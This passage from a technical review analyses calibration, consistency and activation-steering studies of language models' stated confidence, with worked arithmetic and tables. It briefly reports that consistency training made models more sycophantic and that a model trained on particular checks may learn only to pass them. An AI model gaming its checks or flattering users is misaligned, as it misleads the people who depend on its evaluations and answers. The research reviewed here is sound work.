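The theorem of Predd and colleagues covers the total score over the whole cluster, while the 2.8% gain from the smallest consistent change is in the Brier score on the original questions alone, which can improve by less than the total. GPT-5.1, for example, had a Brier score of 0.176 on the negated questions and 0.152 on the originals. Averaging each original forecast with the one its negation implies would give both groups the same score, equal to the mean of the two (0.164) minus a quarter of the average squared negation error (0.047), or 0.152. This would improve the score on the negated questions from 0.176 to 0.152 but leave the score on the originals unchanged.

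### Why recalibration can break consistency

Improving calibration can also make forecasts less consistent. Platt scaling is a standard way to correct probabilities that are too cautious or too extreme. It applies the same straight line to every answer's log-odds:

New log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

A slope (a) above 1 pushes answers away from 50%, and a positive intercept (b) raises all of them. Researchers usually fit both numbers to past outcomes. Yuan and colleagues instead used a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) and an intercept of 0, because language models tend to hedge toward 50%.

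Whether a consistent negation pair stays consistent depends only on the intercept:

1. If an event has log-odds L, its opposite has log-odds −L.
2. After scaling, the two are aL + b and −aL + b.
3. The new probabilities add up to 1 only if these are also opposites, so their sum, 2b, must be 0.

Scaling the log-odds can stop the probabilities in a partition of three or more alternatives from summing to 1, even without an intercept. For example, an answer of 1/3 has log-odds of −0.69. A slope of 1.5 changes this to −1.04, a probability of 26.1%, so three such answers sum to only 0.78. Dividing each by the total would bring the sum back to 1, but it would also return all three to 1/3 and undo the scaling.

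| Answers | Total | Slope and intercept | New answers | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 100% | 1.5 and 0 | 78.1% and 21.9% | 100% |
| 70% and 30% | 100% | 1.5 and 0.5 | 85.5% and 31.6% | 117% |
| 33.3% three times | 100% | 1.5 and 0 | 26.1% three times | 78% |
| 50% and 60% | 110% | 1.5 and 0 | 50% and 64.8% | 115% |
| 45% three times | 135% | 1.5 and 0 | 42.5% three times | 128% |

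The answers in the last two rows are already inconsistent, as real ones are. The slope widens the gap in the negation pair but brings the total for the three alternatives closer to 100%, because that total was too high and the slope lowers every answer that is under 50%.

This helps explain why Platt scaling raised the combined error for negation pairs and partitions by 27.8% in the tests of Yuan and colleagues. Nearly all of the increase came from the negation pairs, whose error rose by 61.4% even though the intercept was 0. The error for partitions with three or more alternatives fell by 4.9%. The forecasts in those partitions probably tended to add up to more than 100%, since lowering every forecast by the same proportion also reduced their error, by 20%. The scaling didn't improve accuracy either, as the Brier score got 1.7% worse.

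Calibration can also improve without consistency improving. Matta and colleagues found that human-feedback training and step-by-step reasoning improved how well a model's confidence matched or predicted correctness, but did not make the confidence coherent.

### Training on consistency

Correcting answers afterwards takes extra calls for every question, so several researchers propose training models to be consistent instead. *Revealed Rationality* suggests a training penalty equal to the largest profit that a Dutch book could guarantee against the model's answers, with the total stake capped. The penalty can be computed without knowing the outcomes, covers every rule of probability that applies to the answers, and changes smoothly as they change. The paper also recommends wording each question in several ways, so that the penalty includes disagreements between paraphrases.

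Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for training on groups of related answers. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't directly penalize two answers that conflict. They propose adding a consistency term to the usual objective:

Objective = score on individual answers + λ × consistency

The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. The first term, which uses outcomes, is necessary because a model can be consistent while ignoring the evidence. For example, it could always give each of four alternatives 25% and its opposite 75%. Its forecast for the alternative that happened would then have a squared error of 0.56, which the consistency term would not penalize.

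Training on outcomes alone improves consistency somewhat. The supervising model still halved its partition errors when trained without a consistency term. The training reward in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* had no consistency term either, so the 15% fall in arbitrage violations was a side effect. Violations fell only 4% on the frequentist metric, and arbitrage violations on the negation check rose 46%, so each rule still needs a direct test after outcome training.

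A model trained on particular checks may learn only to pass those checks. The negation version of ArbitrageForecaster involved no training, but it illustrates how this could happen. Its score on the target check improved steadily while its results on other checks and its Brier score got worse. Fine-tuning against drift likewise removed a violation without reliably improving calibration. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

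Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model write new checks that the first is likely to fail, and *Revealed Rationality* proposes something similar. This would make the checks harder to memorize, but it would not expose a model whose probabilities are consistent but wrong. A developer who trains a model on consistency therefore also needs to measure violations on types of check left out of the training, and Brier scores on questions that have since been resolved.

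## Steering the model's internal confidence signal

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses steering to correct the confidence number a model states, whereas the Gemma experiments used it to find where a model stores its confidence. The paper tests small models from three families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) on four question sets. Like the other studies in this section, it covers only a model's confidence in its own answers, not forecasts of events.

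The confidence prompt shows the model a question, tells it not to solve it, and asks it to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it could. A separate prompt asks for the solution. The rating therefore predicts the model's own performance before it has produced an answer.

### Building a confidence vector

To get high and low ratings for the same question, Miao and Ungar asked each question 11 times, ten of them with a different note attached. One note told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another that it was a capable problem solver. They then built the steering vector in three steps:

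1. For each question q, they averaged the activations from the versions rated above 75%, and subtracted the average from the versions rated below 25%:

   s_q = mean(h, high ratings) − mean(h, low ratings)

2. They averaged these differences over every question that had both kinds of rating:

   v = (1/|Q|) Σ_q s_q

3. They rescaled v to the average length n̄ of the activations at that layer:

   v̂ = n̄ × v / ‖v‖

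While the model writes its rating, the program adds the vector at a strength α:

New h = h + α v̂

Suppose activations had only two entries, and two questions gave differences of (2, 0) and (2, 2). Their average is (2, 1), which has a length of 2.24. If a typical activation has a length of 10, rescaling the average to that length gives (8.9, 4.5), and a strength of 0.25 adds (2.2, 1.1) to the activation.

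Each subtraction compares a question with itself, so topic and difficulty cancel out. Miao and Ungar say this also controls for the wording of the prompt, but the notes differ between the two sides of each subtraction. The low ratings come mainly from prompts that tell the model to be cautious, so the vector may partly encode having received that instruction. The vector can still change the number the model states, but it is weaker evidence about how the model judges its chances without such an instruction.

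### How the number responds to steering strength

The table shows average stated confidence, in percent, at seven steering strengths. The last column shows the results of applying a vector from the base Llama model to its instruction-tuned version.

| Strength | Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, MATH | Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 52.6 | 11.4 |
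| −0.50 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 39.2 |
| −0.25 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 85.8 |
| 0 | 48.1 | 64.7 | 60.2 | 87.8 |
| 0.25 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 92.3 |
| 0.50 | 71.2 | 88.6 | 62.8 | 94.4 |
| 0.75 | 87.7 | 99.0 | 64.1 | 95.8 |

Llama's average confidence on TriviaQA rose from 17.8% to 87.7% across the seven steering strengths, compared with 48.1% without steering. The vector was the same for every question, so the rise did not reflect new information about any of them. The model produced its solutions in a separate run without steering, so its accuracy was the same at all seven strengths, and its average confidence could match that accuracy at only one point on the scale.

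Miao and Ungar describe the response as approximately linear, but its size varies from step to step. Each increase of 0.25 in steering strength moved Llama's average on TriviaQA by between 3.8 and 17.5 points. The instruction-tuned Llama hardly responded to a strength of −0.25, then dropped 46.6 points between −0.25 and −0.50. Someone who tests only one strength could easily conclude that the vector has no effect, or greatly overestimate its effect.

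A vector built only from MATH questions also worked on the other question sets, moving Llama's average on TriviaQA from 6.0% to 76.5%. But Llama's average without steering was 24.2% in that experiment, about half the 48.1% in the table. A vector can't affect an unsteered model, so something else, such as the prompt, must have differed between the two experiments, and their absolute levels are not comparable.

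These are large interventions. If the vector is at right angles to an activation of average length, steering at 0.75 gives the new activation a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.80 with the original. In the Gemma experiments, the similarity stayed above 0.99. Some of the movement may therefore come from pushing activations outside their normal range. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much.

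It also matters that the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in separate runs. When it did both in the same reply, steering reduced its accuracy, and larger shifts in the rating came with larger losses. The abstention experiments of Kumaran and colleagues showed that steering can also affect decisions, so a vector that is active while a model decides whether to answer may change that decision as well as the stated confidence.

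### Confidence and accuracy in the activations

Miao and Ungar argue that the models' activations contain good information about their accuracy, but that the models don't use it when they state their confidence. They had each model attempt every question 50 times, then trained one linear probe to predict the share of correct attempts from the activations and another to predict stated confidence. On new questions, the best accuracy probe for Qwen explained 55% of the variance and the best confidence probe explained 85%. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

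Two quantities can be related even when their directions are at right angles. A chart of people's heights and weights has perpendicular axes, yet taller people tend to weigh more. Similarly, a model could store confidence and accuracy along perpendicular directions and still be more confident on the questions it gets right.

Further tests give better evidence that Qwen's internal signals for confidence and accuracy are only weakly related. When Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power. The directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variance in the other. The strongest correlation between any combination of confidence directions and any combination of accuracy directions was a modest 0.40.

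The confidence and accuracy directions were less clearly separate when computed by a different method. This method found the confidence direction by subtracting the average activation on low-confidence questions from the average on high-confidence ones, and found the accuracy direction in the same way. The two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. They were somewhat aligned, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely have a cosine beyond about 0.05.

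When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activations associated with high confidence resembled those associated with low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for competence. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the written reasoning can't have influenced the rating. Any interference must come from the instruction to solve the problem or from the model's preparation for doing so.

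Three differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which treats stated confidence as an evaluation of the answer. In that paper, Gemma rated an answer it had already given, while the smaller models predicted whether they would succeed. The Gemma vector came from natural differences in confidence between correct answers, while Miao and Ungar's came from differences that the notes induced. The Gemma study also tested whether activations explain stated confidence better than token probabilities do, and a signal can do that without tracking accuracy well.

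The later work on Gemma is closer to Miao and Ungar's view. Kumaran found that the directions for correctness and for the decision to abstain were also roughly at right angles. Across four models, the decision to abstain accounted for 11–48% of the variance in confidence ratings on a ten-class scale, and correctness for at most 5%. Gemma's ratings contained some information about correctness on trivia questions, but a probe on its activations detected wrong answers better. Both lines of work suggest that models have information about their errors that their stated confidence leaves out.

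### Lower ECE without more information

If a model is overconfident, any vector that lowers its ratings by a suitable amount will reduce its ECE, even if the ratings say nothing about which answers are right. Suppose a model gives 95% to 50 answers and 90% to another 50, and half of each group are right. Steering then subtracts 2.5 from the log-odds of every rating:

| | Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
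|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 95% and 90% | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.50 |
| After steering | 60.9% and 42.5% | 0.092 | 0.259 | 0.50 |

The ECE falls by almost 80% and the Brier score by 40%, but a user still can't tell right answers from wrong ones from the ratings. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it shows whether steering has improved their order as well as their scale.

A uniform shift in log-odds can reveal information that rounding had hidden. If a model's internal log-odds for two answers are 4 and 5.5, the probabilities are 98.2% and 99.6%, and a model that rounds to the nearest 5% states 100% for both. Subtracting 4 from both log-odds gives probabilities of 50% and 82%, which the model would state as 50% and 80%. AUROC could then rise, although the steering vector added no information about either answer.

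When a study gives no AUROC, its Brier score can help. If each stated value has its own group b, and a is the overall accuracy, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = miscalibration + a(1 − a) − resolution

Miscalibration = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))²

Resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − a)²

Relabeling the ratings can remove miscalibration, but it can't raise resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between groups. In the example, steering cuts miscalibration from 0.181 to 0.009, while resolution stays at zero. The middle term, a(1 − a), is the score of a constant forecast equal to the accuracy. If a model has a low ECE and a Brier score close to a(1 − a), its stated probabilities are therefore probably little better than giving the same number every time.

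### Steering each question by its own amount

A single strength can't calibrate every question, because some need a higher rating and others a lower one. Miao and Ungar therefore chose a strength for each question:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts how likely the model is to solve the question. A correction fitted on separate questions calibrates this prediction, which becomes the target.
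2. On those separate questions, the researchers measure the average rating at 41 strengths from −2 to 2 and fit a curve.
3. The program looks up the strength at which the curve reaches the target, steers the model by that amount and averages 50 ratings.

In the earlier table, the Llama averages are 56.5% at a strength of 0.25 and 71.2% at 0.50. A straight line between these points gives a strength of about 0.31 for a target of 60%.

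The table shows the results on MATH in percentage points. The mean absolute error is the average distance between a question's rating and the share of 50 attempts that the model got right.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Mean absolute error before | Mean absolute error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

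Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4–7-fold improvement in ECE, but the improvement in their own figures is 3.4-fold for Qwen, 4.0-fold for Llama and 10.6-fold for Mistral. The mean absolute error fell less, by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3. It is a stricter measure because ratings that are too high on some questions and too low on others can cancel out in the ECE but not in the mean absolute error. The study's Brier scores, such as 0.024 for Llama after steering, also compare ratings with the share of correct attempts. A rating of 50% on a question the model solves half the time scores 0 on this version and 0.25 on the usual one, so these scores look much better than ordinary Brier scores would.

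Unlike a uniform shift, this method can add information to the stated number, because the steering strength depends on the question. But all of the added information comes from the probe. A program could display the probe's prediction directly, without steering or collecting 50 ratings, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the steered ratings are better. Steering is useful if the model has to write the number itself, for example in the middle of a longer text.

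The method also requires questions with known answers to train the probe, and the training labels came from 50 attempts at each question. Each new question then requires 50 ratings in addition to the solution. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### Targeting the components that inflate confidence

Zhao and colleagues steered a few components instead of the whole residual stream. They studied small Qwen and Llama models that rated their own answers from 0 to 99. To find the responsible components, they needed a measure of confidence that changes smoothly with the activations, which a printed number does not. They used a difference in logits at the point where the model is about to write its rating:

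Logit difference = mean logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − mean logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

Each logit is for the first token of the number. An intervention that lowers all the logits by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, so that kind of damage doesn't register as lower confidence. When the researchers replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, changes in this measure correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

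They then scored every connection from one component, A, to another, B, on cases where the correct answer *lowered* the model's confidence:

Score = (A's output with the wrong answer − A's output with the correct answer) × gradient of the logit difference with respect to B's input

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in B's input would affect confidence. The researchers averaged it over five points between the two runs, because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even for an important component. Keeping only the 2,000 to 3,000 highest-scoring connections reproduced 70% of the effect.

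In control experiments, these components responded to the answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was correct. When the researchers repeated the search on cases where the correct answer *raised* Qwen's confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The original ten may therefore respond to something like how familiar an answer is to the model.

The researchers intervened on the top ten components in two ways. Ablation replaced each component's output with its average from runs containing the correct answer. Steering subtracted a fraction α, the strength, of the average difference between runs with wrong answers and runs with correct ones, so a strength of 1 would remove the whole difference. (Miao and Ungar's strengths are multiples of an activation's length, so the two scales are not comparable.) The table shows results on all of PopQA, a set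 of factual questions about people, places and works.

| Intervention | Qwen 2.5 3B, ECE | Qwen 2.5 3B, Brier | Llama 3.2 3B, ECE | Llama 3.2 3B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Ablation | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.018 | 0.161 |
| Steering, 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Steering, 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
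| Steering, 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.027 | 0.163 |
| Steering, 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

After ablation, Llama's ratings had a Brier score hardly better than that of a constant 20% rating, even though its ECE fell by 97%, which looks like the best result in the table. Llama answered about 20.3% of the questions correctly, so a constant forecast of 20.3% would have a Brier score of 0.203 × 0.797 = 0.162. The ablated model scored 0.161. This would be expected if the ten components are the main route to the rating, because ablation gives them the same output for every question.

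Steering Llama at 0.5 gave an ECE more than three times as high as ablation did, but a better Brier score of 0.146. Since the average squared gap is at least the square of the average gap, miscalibration was at least 0.063² = 0.004. Resolution was therefore at least 0.162 + 0.004 − 0.146 = 0.020, compared with a maximum of 0.162 for perfect foresight. Choosing the setting with the lowest ECE would have discarded most of this information. The Brier score doesn't show how well the ablated ratings rank the answers, because ratings that vary only slightly around 20% could still put some right answers above wrong ones. AUROC would measure this ranking, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it.

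Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 at a steering strength of 0.5 and then rose again. At 0.8, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. Both scores equal a model's accuracy when it rates every answer at 0%, so Qwen was probably right about 17% of the time and rated nearly all its answers close to zero. Strong steering seems to have turned its overconfidence into underconfidence. If its accuracy was 17%, a constant forecast of 17% would have a Brier score of 0.141, slightly worse than the 0.130 from steering at 0.5.

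Ablation was also unreliable. On MMLU it barely changed Llama's ECE (0.171 to 0.166), while steering reduced it to 0.074. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ablation reduced ECE from 0.647 to 0.155 on PopQA but only from 0.626 to 0.615 on NQOpen, a set of questions from web searches. Steering at 0.6 reduced it to 0.068 on PopQA and 0.109 on NQOpen.

Platt scaling, which adjusts the numbers after the model has written them, had a lower ECE than either intervention in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made. For Llama on PopQA, it reached 0.008. With a positive slope, Platt scaling can't change the ranking of the answers, so even this near-perfect ECE required no new information. It used half of the questions, with their correct answers, to fit its two parameters. But the best steering strengths also come from comparing results on the test questions, which makes steering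 look somewhat better than it is. Zhao and colleagues present their interventions mainly as evidence about the mechanism, not as a replacement for such methods.

### Steering toward the correct answer

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, aimed at correctness instead of confidence. Their method works on multiple-choice questions and changes token probabilities, not stated ones. For each option j, a probe reads the model's activations and predicts the residual, which is the gap between the ideal probability and the model's own:

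r_j = 1 − p_j if option j is correct, and −p_j if it is not

The program subtracts the average predicted residual from each predicted residual, so the corrections add up to zero. It then adds each correction to the option's probability, sets any negative result to zero and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Although the paper calls this steering, it uses the activations only to compute the corrections and leaves the activations unchanged.

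Suppose a model gives four options 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the probe's corrections are −20, +24, −2 and −2 points. The new probabilities are 30%, 54%, 13% and 3%, so the model's choice switches to the second option. A uniform shift in confidence could not change which option ranks first. If accuracy rises on new questions, the corrections must contain information that the original probabilities lacked.

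The table shows results for Mistral 7B. The researchers trained one probe on CommonsenseQA and RACE and another on part of MMLU. They did not use the other four question sets for training.

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% | 64.2% | 0.185 | 0.033 |
| RACE | 61.4% | 74.9% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% | 74.4% | 0.150 | 0.088 |
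| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% | 73.5% | 0.086 | 0.037 |
| HellaSwag | 81.2% | 82.4% | 0.329 | 0.031 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4% | 63.2% | 0.114 | 0.107 |
| Math-MC | 44.9% | 45.7% | 0.202 | 0.032 |

On RACE, accuracy rose by 13.5 points while ECE hardly changed. On Math-MC, ECE fell by 84% while accuracy rose by less than a point. Judged by ECE alone, steering would seem to have worked well on Math-MC and hardly at all on RACE, where accuracy improved most.

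The accuracy gains on the four new sets show that the probe learned more than the quirks of its training questions, but some of the gains may not come from hidden knowledge. The method computes each option's probability from its full text, so the probability depends on wording as well as meaning, and the probe may partly correct for the effect of wording. Training also required 8,400 to 10,000 questions with known answers, and the method doesn't yet extend to open questions, which have no list of options to correct.

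Information about correctness seems to be spread widely through the activations. Miao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and removed 300 of these features one at a time. Each removal changed ECE by about 0.01 percentage points on average, and steering with the 128 most useful features together made both accuracy and ECE slightly worse. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues moved stated confidence across much of its range by changing ten components. It may therefore be much easier to change the number a model states than to make that number depend on whether the answer is right.

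## Interventions aimed at something else

Developers steer models to make them more polite or more cautious, and they remove layers or store weights less precisely to make models cheaper to run. These interventions could also shift the probabilities a model states. Such a shift can easily go unnoticed because developers may not check for it, as a researcher steering confidence would.

### Criterion and sensitivity

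Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, tested whether a steering vector for fear would make Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, give more warnings about dangerous buildings. The model assessed photographs taken after earthquakes and labeled each building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Of the 65 buildings, 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model labeled only 10 of those 37 red, and none of the other 28.

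A model can miss unsafe buildings because it can't tell them from safe ones, or because it gives a warning only when the evidence is overwhelming. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H (the share of unsafe buildings with a red label) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of other buildings with a red label):

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

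Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 and a c of 0.5. If it starts giving warnings on weaker evidence, its hit rate might rise to 84% and its false-alarm rate to 50%, which would leave d′ at 1 but lower c to −0.5.

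Sensitivity (d′) measures discrimination. If the evidence for both kinds of building follows bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. A change in the criterion is a change in response bias.

Zhou built the fear vector by subtracting the model's average activation for photographs of neutral scenes from its average for frightening ones. None of the photographs contained damaged buildings. The program then added half of this difference to the model's activations. The table also includes two comparisons. One used a random vector of the same length. In the other, Zhou left the activations unchanged and lowered the cutoff on the model's probability for "red" until it gave 38 red labels.

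| Condition | Unsafe buildings labeled red (of 37) | Others labeled red (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear vector added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear vector subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lower cutoff, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Steering with a fear vector almost tripled the number of correct warnings, but it also caused ten false alarms. The criterion moved by 1.5, and sensitivity did not improve. A happiness vector added only one correct warning, so the effect doesn't come from emotion vectors in general.

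The fall in sensitivity (d′) from 1.52 to 1.03 may not be real. The unsteered model gave no false alarms, which makes z(F) infinite, so Zhou added 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total before computing the rates. If the unsteered model had given a single false alarm, its d′ would also have been 1.03. Zhou argues that steering is better than lowering the cutoff because it preserves more sensitivity, but that advantage depends on three buildings in each group.

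The sensitivity measure d′ and the criterion c can't distinguish a lower cutoff from evidence that looks equally worse for every building, since both would produce exactly the same labels. Zhou's model gives a way to check because it first wrote a description of the damage, then used the description, along with similar cases and safety rules, to choose a label. Steering only the first stage produced 94% of the increase in correct warnings, while steering only the second, with the description held fixed, added one. The vector therefore acted mainly by changing the evidence in the description. If a model reasons in text before it gives a probability, steering can change the probability in the same way.

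### Fear and the weight of a probability

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, measured how fear affects the way a model uses probabilities that the prompt supplies. They offered Qwen3-4B choices such as a guaranteed $5 or a 10% chance of $100. From many such choices, they estimated the guaranteed amount that the model treated as equal to each gamble, and from those amounts a weighting function:

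w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

Here p is the probability in the prompt and w(p) is the weight it gets in the choice. If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. If α is 1 and β is 2, the weight is p², so 10% counts as 1%, 50% as 25% and 90% as 81%.

Without steering, and with reasoning turned on, the fitted curve was close to a straight line. A fear vector made the model underweight small and moderate probabilities but had little effect on high ones. A prompt telling the model to act afraid had a much stronger effect, making it give little weight even to high probabilities. When prompted, the model reasoned about fear, noting for example that the user wanted it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid gambles, whereas the vector gave the reasoning itself a frightened tone. Prompting for a trait is therefore a poor substitute for steering toward it, even when both move choices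 in the same direction.

These weights are not stated probabilities. A model that treats a 50% chance of $100 as worth $25 may be acting as if the chance were 25%. Or it may use the correct 50% but value each extra dollar less than the last. If the value of money rises with its square root, $100 is worth 10 units, and half of that is 5, which is also the value of $25. For gambles with a single prize, we can't distinguish a larger β from this kind of diminishing value using the guaranteed amounts alone. Tak and colleagues also fitted the value of money and found that it flattened under fear. The results show that fear steering makes the model avoid risk, but not that it would state a different chance of winning if asked.

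### Numbers about the model's own state

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) uses a model's numerical ratings of itself as the outcome. Eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each took part in 100 ten-turn conversations. At every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They computed each rating as an average of the ten digits, weighted by their token probabilities, and removed the question before the conversation continued.

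They then steered each model along a direction for the state it was rating. The ratings moved as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average change across models between the negative and positive settings was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state.

A control with random vectors weakens this result. In the two smallest Llama models, Martorell and Bianchi repeated the test with 20 random vectors of the same length, and only four of the eight effects were larger than those of every random vector. A vector no better than a random one would have a larger effect than all 20 about 5% of the time, so four such results out of eight are unlikely to be chance. But the other four effects could come simply from disturbing the model.

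The ratings were also not very specific to the states they were meant to measure. After the question, a rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in 9 of the 32 combinations, and chance alone would give 8. A finer comparison showed that ratings were slightly more closely related to the matching probe than to the others. Still, a rating that changes when a researcher steers "happiness" may not measure happiness in particular.

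Asking for a rating also changed the state, moving the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply moved them just as far. Where the ratings and probes had a clear positive relationship, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. Part of that increase may be trivial, since the later reading comes from the token where the model produces the number. Confidence may behave differently from these states, because in the Gemma experiments a confidence signal had formed before any request for a rating appeared.

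### Why the average effect misleads

Real steering vectors shift the log-odds of different answers by different amounts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on Llama-2-7B chat, an older model, with 36 sets of questions about traits and attitudes. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers measured the difference between the two answers' logits. The average difference moved in the intended direction with all seven ways of building the vector, but on about a third of individual questions the difference moved the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the question set.

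An average can hide shifts in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives ten answers a probability of 50%, and steering raises the log-odds of seven by 1 and lowers those of the other three by 1. Seven answers are then at 73% and three are at 27%, but the average change in log-odds is +0.4, the same as if all ten had risen to 60%.

Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences they averaged to build the vector pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were clearly separated along that vector. A researcher can check both before steering. Braun's 2025 thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends this work and concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a trait.

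Different prompts also produced different vectors for the same trait, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors worked about equally well on average. Two vectors that work equally well for a trait could therefore affect the model's probabilities differently.

Steering can also destroy the order of a set of items. In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) studied how strongly a word suggests that a stronger word would be wrong. "Some" usually suggests "not all", while "warm" rarely suggests "not hot". Cho shifted the representations of such sentences toward the suggested meaning and compared how 121 word pairs ranked before and after. Using the same strength for every pair erased the original order, with rank correlations between −0.02 and 0.05 in the four models. Varying the strength by pair gave correlations between 0.27 and 0.39.

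Adding a large enough vector would have this effect on any set of items, because the shifted representations would all point in nearly the same direction. The better result with varied strengths is harder to interpret, since Cho chose which pairs got which strength, and that choice may have restored some of the order. The experiment also shifted representations taken from the models, not the activations of a running model, and measured similarity instead of probability. It gives a reason to check whether steering changes the ranking of a model's probabilities, but it doesn't show how much that ranking usually changes.

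### Predicting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, initiative and the disclosure of uncertainty, and steered two Gemma models and a Qwen model toward each behavior for which they had a working vector. Another language model then scored the replies from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. To estimate how steering toward one behavior affected another, the researchers fitted a straight line to the second behavior's scores at five steering strengths and averaged the slopes over 96 prompts.

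Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 pairs for each behavior steered. A typical significant effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. Random controls are still necessary for probabilities, because random vectors had larger effects on the numbers in *Don't Ask*.

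Side effects were often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviors where steering toward each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. For example, in the smaller Gemma model, steering toward thoroughness made replies disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough.

Many researchers try to anticipate side effects by checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions. This can't work when A's effect on B is the opposite of B's effect on A, because the similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector at right angles to a model's confidence direction may therefore still change the model's confidence.

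Their alternative uses only text from the unsteered model:

1. A probe r_j learns to predict the score for behavior j from the activations at a later layer.
2. A matrix W learns to predict the later layer's activations from those at the layer where steering takes place.
3. For a steering vector v_i, the predicted side effect is the dot product of W v_i and r_j.

The first two terms of the product describe how the vector changes by the time it reaches the later layer, and the probe describes how that change would affect the behavior. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting size, and a behavior's average sensitivity to steering better predicted which effects would be largest.

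Since the target behavior needs only a probe, a researcher could in principle use one for stated confidence. But the results cover how a judge read the replies, and a reply can express more uncertainty in words while its percentages stay the same.

### When the text breaks down

Strong steering can make it impossible to measure any probability. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered models toward an unrelated subject while they explained everyday topics. Weak steering did little, and strong steering made the text incoherent and repetitive. The right strength also depended on the vector, so using the same strength for every vector turned some replies into gibberish and barely affected others.

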